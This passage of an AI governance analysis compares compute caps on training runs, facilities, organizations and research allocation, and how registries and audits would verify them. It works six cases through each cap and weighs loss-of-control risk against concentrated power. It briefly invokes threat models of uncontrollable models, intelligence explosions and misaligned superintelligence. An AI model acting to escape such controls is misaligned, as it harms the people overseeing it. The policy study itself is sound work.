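A chip registry would give inspectors records instead of estimates. Under Shavit's proposal, every chip would have a permanent serial number, and inspectors would track the chip from the factory through packaging and shipping to its owner. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and losses. Inspectors would ask to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers, which would expose an owner who had secretly sold some.

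New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A registry would be less complete for the millions of chips already sold, because it would have to start with what their owners declared.

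A registry of owners also leaves out tenants. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but it labels as "speculative" its claim that Google DeepMind uses them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it.

A cloud company knows who rents its chips because it bills them. Under a "know your customer" rule like those for banks, it would verify each customer's identity and ultimate parent company, and report how many chips the customer rented and when. A regulator would then add up the reports. If a company rented 300,000 chips from each of four providers, none of the four would see a violation of a one-million-chip cap, but the total would be 1.2 million.

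Companies that use their own chips have no provider to report them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the main limit of the comparison with banking, where the money passes through an institution that can check it. Inspectors would need the registry for these companies and providers' customer reports for tenants. Financial audits could support both, since a purchase of a million H100s, about $30 billion at 2025 prices, should appear in a company's accounts.

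Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but only *A Narrow Path* and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues include customer checks. A per-entity cap would require developing these checks further.

### Cost, trade secrets and error

The table compares the checks needed for each cap.

| | Per-run cap | Per-facility cap | Per-entity cap |
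|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Trusted clusters, up to one sensor per chip, perhaps new chips | Satellite images, site visits, cameras | Registry, customer reports, financial audits |
| Trade secrets at risk | Models, data and training methods | Size and layout of sites | Total capacity and supply contracts |
| Likely error | Hidden work of up to 5.9 percent of capacity in the best A100 case | Few misses above 10,000 H100-equivalents without concealment, many below | 22 percent of chips not yet traced to a company, with tenants less certain |

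The per-run cap is the most expensive and intrusive to check. Baker and colleagues estimate that small error margins might require millions of sensors, one on every data-center chip. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. They consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because a competitor learns much less from a data center's location than from the model inside it. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

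Counting chips can sometimes make workload checks unnecessary. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP per training run, a site with 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would need about 80 years to reach the limit. Inspectors would only have to count the chips and confirm that the site wasn't working with others on the same run. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same site could exceed the limit in a month, so inspectors would also have to check what it was computing.

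Tracking chips can replace searching for secret buildings. If governments registered every new chip, a hidden site could contain only older or stolen chips. Inspectors would still need to visit sites to catch false entries in the registry.

Workload checks can't replace ownership records, however. Perfect transcripts could prove that every training run in the world was legal without revealing that one company controlled most of the chips. A perfect registry could show that Google owned five million chips, but not what it had trained on them. A power meter might help to check the compute disclosures required under an allocation cap, since it can distinguish training from inference, but it can't show whether the inference served a customer or the company's own researchers.

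Whistleblowers and interviews can provide evidence under any of the caps, and governments could use them without new technology. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4. Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know about a training run. This would weaken checks on training runs more than checks on facilities or organizations, because a company would probably still need people to build and maintain its data centers and pay for the chips.

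## Six hard cases put to all the caps

The differences between the caps are easiest to see when all of them face the same conduct. Suppose a country adopts four limits:

- 10^26 FLOP for one training run
- 100,000 H100-equivalents at one facility
- one million H100-equivalents for one organization
- 15 percent of an organization's compute for capabilities research

The numbers are only for comparison, and different ones would change some of the answers. At 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 percent utilization, as before, a facility at its cap reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and an organization at its cap does so in about three. Each case applies each cap on its own. Because an allocation cap is a percentage of a total, the company has one million chips unless otherwise stated.

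### A run of 10^27 FLOP at one site

A company wants to train a single model with 10^27 FLOP, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4. This poses a catastrophic training risk. The run cap forbids it, and the company knows before it starts that the run would be ten times the limit.

The facility cap only slows the run. A site with 100,000 chips would need 289 days. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and that the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as many. With about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could finish the run in less than four weeks, while the Huawei campus would need almost a year. The Huawei campus might exceed the cap, because Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for it is 36,000 to 141,000.

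A 289-day run could be worthwhile under a simple model of opportunity costs. Epoch AI has used such a model to estimate the longest sensible training run, given that a developer who starts later can use better methods and hardware. If the law fixes a site's chips, a simpler version applies, in which only methods improve. Suppose training methods improve threefold a year, the developer has a deadline, and it cannot change methods during the run. Each month of waiting then leaves less machine time but makes the remaining time more productive. The two effects balance when the time left is 1/ln 3 of a year, or about 11 months, in which the site can do about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

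A facility cap of 100,000 chips thus discourages single-site runs much larger than 10^27 but does not prevent them. A developer who expects the law to tighten, or sees no better methods coming, might still train for two years.

The organization cap permits the run, which takes one million chips 29 days. It would still affect SpaceX, because Colossus 2 alone is over the limit. The allocation cap leaves 150,000 chips for research, so the run takes 193 days if the company gives up every other experiment. The cap allows this, though the company might well refuse to do it.

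### Thousands of small experiments

Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each and learns to train ten times more efficiently. No single experiment produces a dangerous model, but the work also raises catastrophic training risk, because the laboratory can then use a legal run of 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 10^27.

All the experiments together use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what the cap allows for one run, and a full facility could complete them in about two weeks. The run, facility and organization caps therefore permit them and leave plenty of room for larger experiments. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that number per month and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a run cap of 10^26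 FLOP would allow each of these runs.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of these gains. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level. A model that used to need 32,000 H100s for 90 days would now need 3,200. The run cap counters neither effect unless a regulator lowers it.

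The counting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* could change the verdict. Aguirre traces every calculation that could have affected a model, including the work of other AI systems, back to the point where a human made a significant change. Trial models do not count toward the total if the developer discards them "on the basis of human judgment". This implies that trials do count if an AI system decides which to keep. In a laboratory where AI agents run the research, the 5,000 experiments could use up half the allowance for the final run. The rule becomes stricter as research becomes more automated, which is when it matters most. However, a company could have an employee approve each choice, and inspectors would have to decide whether the approvals were genuine.

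The allocation cap is the only one of the four that specifically limits experiments. A company that uses 66 percent of its million chips for research could run these 5,000 experiments in about two days, and under the cap they would take about ten. That delay is trivial, but the example assumes researchers are more efficient than they are. They run many failed experiments and have to study one batch before they can design the next. At the usual rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. Under Tadepalli's formula, if the company's total compute stayed fixed, the cap would stretch those two years to between four and nine, depending on how much it also cut AI labor.

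Nobody can currently narrow that range much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute, but that it isn't publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

### Ten million copies working for one owner

An organization runs ten million copies of a lawful model, all for its own use. This raises the danger of accumulated power, even if each copy is harmless. The run cap permits it because no training takes place. The facility cap also permits it, because the organization can divide the one million chips it needs, at ten copies per chip, among ten sites. Copies that work separately run just as well far apart.

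The organization cap's limit of exactly ten million copies is misleadingly precise. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the number of copies also depends on how fast chips can fetch a model from memory. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew that much while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6 times. Capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose by about 77 percent. A company whose chips improved at the average rate could go from ten million copies to almost 18 million while its official total stayed at one million H100-equivalents. A regulator mainly worried about the number of copies would do better to measure how many tokens per second the chips can produce with a standard model.

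It also matters how many chips everyone else has. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July figures for more than 60 very large sites, some still under construction. Together they have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, of which one million is a little over 2 percent. Ten million copies would be an enormous workforce. It might have no rival within a small country, but dozens of other organizations worldwide could have one just as large.

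The allocation cap permits all ten million copies, as long as no more than 1.5 million of them work on building better AI. This is nearly the opposite of what is needed to address this danger, because the cap restricts the copies doing research and not the ones used against other people.

### Five companies pooling their chips

Five companies have one million chips each, and each company sets aside 100,000 of them at one site. They connect the sites by fiber and train a joint model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 23 days. The training is as dangerous as it would be at a single company. It may also add to the accumulation of power if the companies keep the model to themselves and act together.

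The run cap forbids this if regulators count all the compute used to train the model. If they instead counted each company's contribution separately, all five companies would be within the limit at 8 × 10^25 FLOP each. The facility cap permits five sites that each use their full allowance, unless the law treats connected sites as one facility, in which case their combined total is five times the limit.

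The organization cap permits the project even if the law treats it as a new organization, because it would hold only 500,000 chips. Regulators could object only by treating the five parent companies as one organization with five million. That might be justified if the companies had effectively merged, but it would be excessive for one joint project. The allocation cap also permits the project, since each company has used 10 percent of its compute and has 5 percent left for its own research.

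Pooling compute speeds up a training run more than it speeds up research in general. Five times as many chips can finish a run in about a fifth of the time. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research only 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If that relation holds for larger ratios, a pool with five times the compute of one member would do research about 2.3 times as fast as that member alone. A run cap therefore removes the biggest reason to pool.

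Existing projects resemble this case only in part. Covenant-72B's participants pooled their chips over the internet, but the run used only about half a percent of the illustrative run cap. Large companies also share sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a data center under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, with a projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028. That would be 51 times the facility cap and, if chips count toward both owner and user, more than five times the organization cap for each company. But the site serves one laboratory, so it isn't a pooled run.

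Some policy proposals call for pooling. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* describes proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would jointly develop powerful systems. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes combining domestic regulation and two international institutions with a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies. Such a partnership would probably need an exemption from a run cap of 10^26 if it trained the most capable models.

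### One owner with many sites and subsidiaries

One owner divides three million chips among 60 sites of 50,000, and six subsidiaries hold half a million chips each. This is mainly a problem of accumulated power, because the owner can run 30 million copies. It can also become a training problem, because the chips together could perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 hours.

The run cap lets the owner have the chips but forbids using them for any run above 10^26 operations, wherever those take place. The facility cap permits the whole arrangement because every site is at half the limit. Its only effect on a large run is that the owner has the trouble of connecting the sites.

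Connecting data centers can be difficult. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. SpaceX instead rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google's experience with runs across several sites shows that good engineering can overcome such problems, and the rental price shows that chips remain very valuable even when their owner can't connect them to its other chips. Poor connections might therefore prevent one enormous run without doing much to reduce the owner's power.

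The result under the organization cap depends on how the law defines an organization. The owner is three times over the limit if the law adds up all compute under one ultimate parent, but if it counts each legal company separately, each one complies.

Subsidiaries make less difference to an allocation cap. If an owner splits three million chips equally among six subsidiaries, each may use 15 percent of its half million, or 75,000. Together they may use 450,000, which is also 15 percent of three million, so the owner gains nothing as long as the law covers every part of the company. If the law covers only named laboratories, as the California bill apparently would, the owner could avoid the cap by moving its research to a subsidiary that isn't on the list.

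Lifland argues that people can get around almost any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Dean and Larsen recommend that each company say explicitly in its published disclosure that it isn't doing capabilities research on outside compute. The statement wouldn't reveal a hidden subsidiary, but a company using one for this research would be lying rather than just staying silent, and regulators could punish it for that.

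### An exempt government project

A country has ten million H100-equivalents. Its government takes control of six million for a national AI project and exempts the project from all four caps. The project raises both dangers at once, because it can finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in five days or operate 60 million copies of a model.

Such projects have serious advocates. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI from Silicon Valley discussion to a recommendation by a congressional commission. It draws on 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists on how a national project could succeed or fail. BlueDot Impact describes a version in which the leading companies merge into one central project. It also mentions national "chip reserves", which a government could buy and lease out under its own conditions.

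The case for a government exemption is weak for catastrophic training risk. If the country adopted the run cap because nobody knows how to control the resulting model, government ownership does not solve that problem. A government may have better security against theft, which is a reason to let it store dangerous models but not to assume that it can control them.

An exemption also changes what the organization cap does. With private companies limited to one million chips each, the project would be six times as large as any of them, and they could not legally catch up. But if the exemption covers the project and not its suppliers, and rented chips count toward both owner and tenant, no supplier could own more than one million chips. The project would then have to use at least six suppliers or buy its own chips, which a government with a large budget could easily do.

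Without the exemption, the organization cap would forbid five million of the six million chips, and the run cap would forbid the 10^27 run. The caps fail here because the exemption leaves these chips uncovered, and changing the limits would not fix this.

### The verdicts side by side

| Case | Main danger | Run cap | Facility cap | Organization cap | Allocation cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^27 FLOP at one site | Catastrophic training | Forbids | Slows to 289 days | Permits, in 29 days | Slows to 193 days |
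| Experiments that make training ten times more efficient | Catastrophic training | Permits | Permits | Permits | Slows, by an uncertain amount |
| Ten million copies for one owner | Accumulation of power | Permits | Permits, over ten sites | Permits, exactly at the limit | Permits, with at most 1.5 million on AI research |
| Five companies pool 500,000 chips for 4 × 10^26 FLOP | Both | Forbids, if the count follows the model | Permits, unless connected sites count as one | Permits | Permits |
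| One owner, three million chips, many sites and subsidiaries | Accumulation of power | Permits the chips but no run above the cap | Permits | Forbids, if the count follows the parent | Permits, with 450,000 research chips |
| Exempt government project | Both | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |

### What one cap implies about another

The caps would be partly redundant if obeying one meant obeying another. Whether it does follows from the training formula, with one more term for sites that work together:

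**largest possible run = chips per site × connected sites × speed per chip × utilization × time**

A facility cap limits only the number of chips at one site. To limit a run's total compute, the law also has to limit how long the run lasts and prevent other sites from joining it. A single site with 100,000 chips stays below 10^26 FLOP if no run may last longer than 29 days. If runs may last 90 days, the cap has to fall to 32,000 chips, and if they may last a year, to about 7,900. Ten connected sites would reach 10^26 FLOP ten times as fast. The law could ban connections between sites, but that would also outlaw ordinary multi-site training well below the run cap.

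An organization cap limits the product of the first two terms for one owner, so splitting sites doesn't help. But it limits training only very loosely, because one million chips can do 126 times the computation allowed by the run cap in a year. To rule out a run of 10^26 operations within a year, the organization cap would also have to fall to about 7,900 chips. An organization that size could run only 79,000 copies of the model, so the country would give up most of its commercial AI services to prevent a training run that a run cap forbids directly. Even then, several organizations could exceed the limit by pooling their chips.

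A run cap does not in turn limit the stock of chips, the number of copies or the size of a building. A company could own all 44 million H100-equivalents in the world and keep every training run below 10^26.

If one organization owns all the chips at a site, the organization cap limits that site to one million. It doesn't limit the total at a site that several organizations share, and a facility cap doesn't limit the total for an organization that can keep adding sites.

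An allocation cap alone sets no absolute limit, because 15 percent of an unlimited total is unlimited. Combined with the organization cap, it limits research to 150,000 chips, but in a year those chips could still complete a single run 19 times as large as the run cap allows.

### Which pairs close which gaps

At practical levels, complying with one cap does not guarantee complying with the others, so a country that wants several of these protections needs several caps. The most useful pair is a run cap and an organization cap. The run cap forbids the 10^27 run and the pooled run, while the organization cap limits copies and applies to the owner with six subsidiaries. Together they still permit the experiments, the exempt project, and 126 maximum-size runs per organization each year.

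A limit on the stock of chips also helps a run cap last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two rival countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips. In the main example, compute doubles every six months. A country that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. After two years of the agreement, it would need less than six months because it would have far more chips to cheat with. The leader would therefore have less time to notice and respond.

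In the example, voluntary cooperation is worthwhile only while the response time is at least 6.89 months, so cooperation lasts until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on illustrative assumptions about what each country values, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last. The mechanism is more convincing, because more chips do shorten a secret run. In Gan's equations, the time to catch up would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing.

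A per-organization cap wouldn't quite achieve this. A country could keep founding new organizations with one million chips each, and a government that decided to cheat could order them to pool their chips. An agreement between countries would therefore need a limit on each country's total, or on chip production.

Addressing the experiments requires a run cap combined with a limit on research. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues that training compute tracks capability reasonably well, especially when the law also restricts algorithmic progress. A stricter research limit keeps a given run cap useful for longer.

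How much longer progress would take is a guess. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* informally estimates that a treaty like this one would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a tenfold gain in efficiency that used to take two years would take about 20 at 10 percent of the earlier effort. An allocation cap of 15 percent is much milder, because a company that used 66 percent of its compute for research would keep almost a quarter of its earlier research compute.

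Adding an organization cap to the allocation cap stops research compute from growing with the company's total. Together, the two caps also slow the experiments and limit copies, but they still allow the 10^27 run to be completed in 193 days. Adding a run cap prevents that. The three caps together address every case in the table to some degree except the exempt project.

A facility cap of 100,000 chips adds little to any of these combinations, because it delays someone who breaks the run cap by only 29 days, which is too little time to catch them. A cap of about 7,900 chips would extend the delay to a year and be a useful backstop if inspectors could find connected sites. A facility cap with an organization cap is the weakest pair, because a company could obey both and still complete the 10^27 run in about a month by connecting ten full sites.

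Aguirre pairs his run cap with a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on a working AI system. Keep the Future Human argues that the two together could probably prevent runaway superintelligence, though some powerful and dangerous systems might remain.

Each of the ten million copies performs about 10^13 operations per second (50 tokens at 2 × 10^11 operations each), so together they perform about 10^20, which is the speed limit. If they work as one coordinated system, the organization could add no more. If they work on separate tasks, each is counted separately and runs at one ten-millionth of the limit. The pair therefore addresses a single system that thinks too fast for humans to oversee, but not an owner with a vast number of separate workers.

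Other plans combine a cap with a tax. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes layered restrictions on research compute and a tax on deployment based on the model's capability. The tax would make deploying ten million copies more expensive, which might deter a company that has to earn a profit from them. It would do much less to deter an owner who wanted the copies for political power and could afford the tax.

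Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a temporary pause, since it is the simplest measure to enforce, and then moving on to either minimum shares for customers and published safety work or a limit on which models may do AI research. They recommend choosing only one of those two. Eventually, they would like independent assessors to estimate the risk from each company, with a legal maximum of, for example, less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company could then move faster by using safer methods, which none of the four compute caps would reward. However, the estimates would be subjective, and they concede that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse such a system more easily than a simple rule.

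Every combination of caps also needs separate enforcement. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare technical limits on chips, the tracing of chips and users, and legal force to the legs of a tripod, because enforcement fails if any one is missing. For example, a FLOP limit built into new chips is of little use if nobody knows where the old ones are. Regulators also gain little from a perfect registry if the activity it reveals is legal.

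The only remedy for the exempt project is to bind the government itself. A legislature can apply the caps to its own agencies, but it can also repeal them. A treaty makes repeal harder because other governments would object and could resume their own programs. Scher and colleagues put state projects under the same limits as private ones in their draft. They accept that the restrictions might one day end, perhaps once the world has a jointly monitored project that proceeds cautiously. That project would have to be exempt from the run cap to do its work, and the countries monitoring it would have to agree on who controlled its chips.

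## Where limiting dangerous training and limiting power conflict

A run cap and an organization cap are useful together because they address different dangers. But a measure against one danger can increase the other, and this is likely in at least four situations.

### More organizations that could train a dangerous model

If no organization could hold more than one million of the world's roughly 44 million H100-equivalents, and each chip counted toward only one holder, at least 44 organizations would share them. Each could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days, so an agreement to stop would need all 44 to consent instead of a handful of leading laboratories.

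Suppose, for illustration, that each organization has an independent 1 percent chance per year of training a model it can't control. With five organizations, the chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent a year. With 44, it is about 36 percent. This overstates the difference, because many of the 44 would never train a frontier model, and a company that had to give up most of its chips would probably train smaller models. But the risk still grows with the number of organizations able to train such a model.

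The best reply is that a run cap can apply to all 44. If nobody may train above the cap, an extra organization adds no lawful way to exceed it. The problem is then enforcement, since inspectors have more companies to watch, each with enough chips to break the cap within days. Rivals may help inspectors. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* points out that companies with access to each other's research would have an incentive to report a competitor's recklessness, though they would all share a bias against industry-wide rules.

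### Spreading compute under a common ceiling

The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), gives its two most important goals as preventing loss of control and preventing extreme concentration of power. Plan A tries to limit both dangers at once. It is a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

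Existing companies would keep their data centers and continue training models. Several companies would share each research campus. American and Chinese monitors would log what the chips there did, and any member of the public could buy computing time. The parameters of new models would stay secret, but nearly all research would be public, including code and algorithms, so a company with as many chips as a competitor could build a comparable model.

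According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would put every company under the same compute cap and give other countries a share of compute for joining. Under the plan's forecast, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader by 2035. The table shows the split among countries reported in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*.

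| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought critique, worries about what happens if the deal collapses. Plan A holds back software but lets the world's stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year could take less than a day by 2040. The estimate is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a range of 3.5 to 8 times faster for each tenfold increase in compute, which by 2040 would shorten a year to between two and a half days and two hours.

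The number of companies and countries able to set off such an explosion would also grow, and any government that suspected another of preparing one would be tempted to move first. This is the problem of the 44 organizations on a world scale. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

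Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent this. American data centers would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the rival government. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy the American data centers knowing that it would lose its own in return, and a few days of hesitation might be too long. A third power would make deterrence harder still, because if some of Europe's data centers were within reach only of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

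Davidson would rather stop adding chips and let capability rise slowly through software, partly because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to give up existing ones. *Suggestions For Further Work* also lists an agreement to limit each country's chips among the serious alternatives to Plan A. Such a limit would reduce the risk from a breakdown without requiring one company or country to hold most of the chips. Davidson thinks its main drawback is that capability gained through software is probably harder to keep safe than capability gained through larger models whose reasoning people can read.

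### Protecting the leader's advantage

A cap on training runs doesn't restrict the use of models that are already trained. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP just before a cap of 10^26 FLOP took effect. It could run as many copies as its chips allowed, while no rival could legally train at the same scale. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, rivals would need about a year and a half to match the model under the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would need more than five and a half years. The lower cap is safer but protects the company's lead for longer. Restrictions on research help the cap stay effective, but they would extend that lead further.

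A supporter of the cap can reply that it restricts the leading company most, because that company is usually best placed to train the next, larger model. Without a cap, the leader could spend its revenue on more chips and use them to extend its lead. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that a slower pace gives other companies and countries time to catch up, and that publishing algorithms helps them do it.

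This is a good answer to the worry that one company will have a much better model than anyone else, but only an organization cap would limit how many copies of a model the company could run.

Publishing algorithms also reduces safety, because the information that lets a lawful competitor catch up is just as useful to someone training in secret. The AI Futures Project guesses that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if research were public, compared with about 14 percent if researchers had to stay inside sealed data centers. These percentages are very rough. The project still prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

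Between countries, a run cap can instead erase a lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Lifland and colleagues think American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer American methods to steal. That would soften the loss of the lead but probably not prevent it, which is one reason both groups want an international agreement.

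### Who controls the monitored chips

A government that can check every large training run can also decide who uses large amounts of compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They name three features a government could abuse: gathering AI infrastructure in fewer places, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, would have international inspectors oversee chip consolidation within each country.

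The treaty's Executive Council, which begins with the United States and China, could admit other countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want few members because a small council can change the rules quickly, but they also want nearly every country to sign the treaty. Most signatories would therefore be subject to rules they could not vote to change.

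They argue that the present course is much more likely to end in authoritarianism. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give governments time to set up institutions before anyone had that power. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. To prevent abuse of the new powers, they suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries.

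This argument is more convincing the sooner superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If it is a few years away, a two-country council looks much safer than a handful of executives. But governments would gain the new powers long before the danger that justified them if superintelligence is decades away. The draft also works out the inspection powers in detail but gives only a short list of safeguards.

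A stricter cap on training requires a more powerful overseer, because smaller clusters can reach it. Governments would have to find and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap were 10^27 FLOP, they could leave thousands of smaller owners alone, since even 1,000 H100s would take decades to reach it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Plan A, objecting that its monitoring equipment would let governments read almost everything people do with AI. The plan would allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers without keeping any record of their requests. Another 100 million would have a partial guarantee of privacy. Up to 100 billion would have none, which at that limit is about 99.9 percent of the compute. According to the critique, the plan also has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving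 the deal but nothing comparable to make them respect privacy.

One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the plan would still work with much more private use, and even without its ban on new models with public parameters. He thinks surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt.

Another question in the critique is how the two governments would settle a disagreement. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue on the phone until China gives way. A country is unlikely to make its economy vulnerable to its main rival on those terms. The scenario's author replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that even this arrangement is better than no agreement.

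Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of Plan A's text, thinks the talk of dystopia is exaggerated. He compares the chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. He guesses that the rules would raise the chip industry's regulatory burden from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile. The comparison is fair for the factories, but inspecting a pharmacy doesn't give the government access to a large share of what people read and write.

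Alexander accepts a different objection, that a less idealistic government could ban models with public parameters and skip the requirement to publish algorithms. A commenter on *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more generally that any plan that spreads power has a close variant that keeps power with the people carrying it out, and that they would have every reason to choose it. This seems the most serious problem with enforcing caps through central control, because the measures that concentrate power can work without the ones that spread it.

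### Exempting the state

An organization cap that exempts the government could leave the state as the only holder of a very large stock of compute. Séb Krier, a policy writer who used to work for the British government, argues against this in a critique of Plan A, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes at length. He says that historically states have been behind the worst abuses of power more often than businesses have, and that replacing one powerful actor with another does not solve the problem.

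The AI Futures Project answers that the American government already has most of this power. A president could use the Defense Production Act to take over a company, or block its models with export controls. Officials can already look inside data centers, so monitoring that publishes its results would mainly let everyone else see what the government sees.

That is a reasonable defense of monitoring, but it doesn't justify exempting the state from a cap. A government that seizes private chips in an emergency has to give orders that companies, courts and legislators can resist. If it already owns and runs the chips lawfully, nobody gets that opportunity.

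A better argument for an exemption is that a state may need a great deal of compute to defend itself against countries with no cap, and an elected government answers to voters and courts in a way that a company does not. Much then depends on whether those checks apply to the exempt project. Under Plan A, courts, legislators and foreign monitors could all examine how frontier models were trained, which would make it hard for a government to build in a secret loyalty to its leader. A secret military project would have no such protection. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project prepare detailed plans for responding to internal power grabs, but the people planning a power grab might also be responsible for carrying out those plans.

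China shows why counting organizations may not be enough. In the scenario, power would not concentrate there by default, because the country is behind in AI. Friedman objects that this accounts only for the global race, and that AI could give the Communist Party even more power at home. If the Party can direct every large Chinese company, dividing chips among more companies won't restrain it.

Davidson has a related fear about China's larger share under Plan A. He thinks that if the agreement failed and China won the race that followed, the likely result would be a single global dictator. Even so, he judges that the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance.

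### Disagreements over which danger comes first

Scher and colleagues prioritize preventing loss of control over preventing extreme concentrations of power. They consider both serious risks of AI, but think humanity could probably survive concentrated power, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly cause extinction. They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. On this view, a run cap is essential even if it strengthens some governments, and an organization cap is worthwhile only if it doesn't make the run cap harder to enforce. But they suggest that world leaders could require progress on concentrated power before lifting the restrictions.

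People who worry most about concentrated power disagree about policy because they disagree about who is most likely to abuse it. Someone who fears a dominant company has good reason to want an organization cap, but someone who fears the state may oppose the registry and inspections that such a cap needs. *Is it Actually a Deal?* favors narrowing the gap between the models that AI companies use internally and the ones they sell, and making public how companies train their models. Neither measure requires a limit on chips. The commenter who expects governments to choose the power-concentrating variant concludes that only an indefinite halt to frontier AI would avoid the problem.

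Others reject compute caps altogether, partly because of the benefits people would lose. Krier prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions in a few specific areas of risk such as biosecurity. He thinks Plan A's forecasts of explosive growth are overstated, and that a ceiling is a poor way to spread technology, much as rent control is a poor way to increase housing supply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

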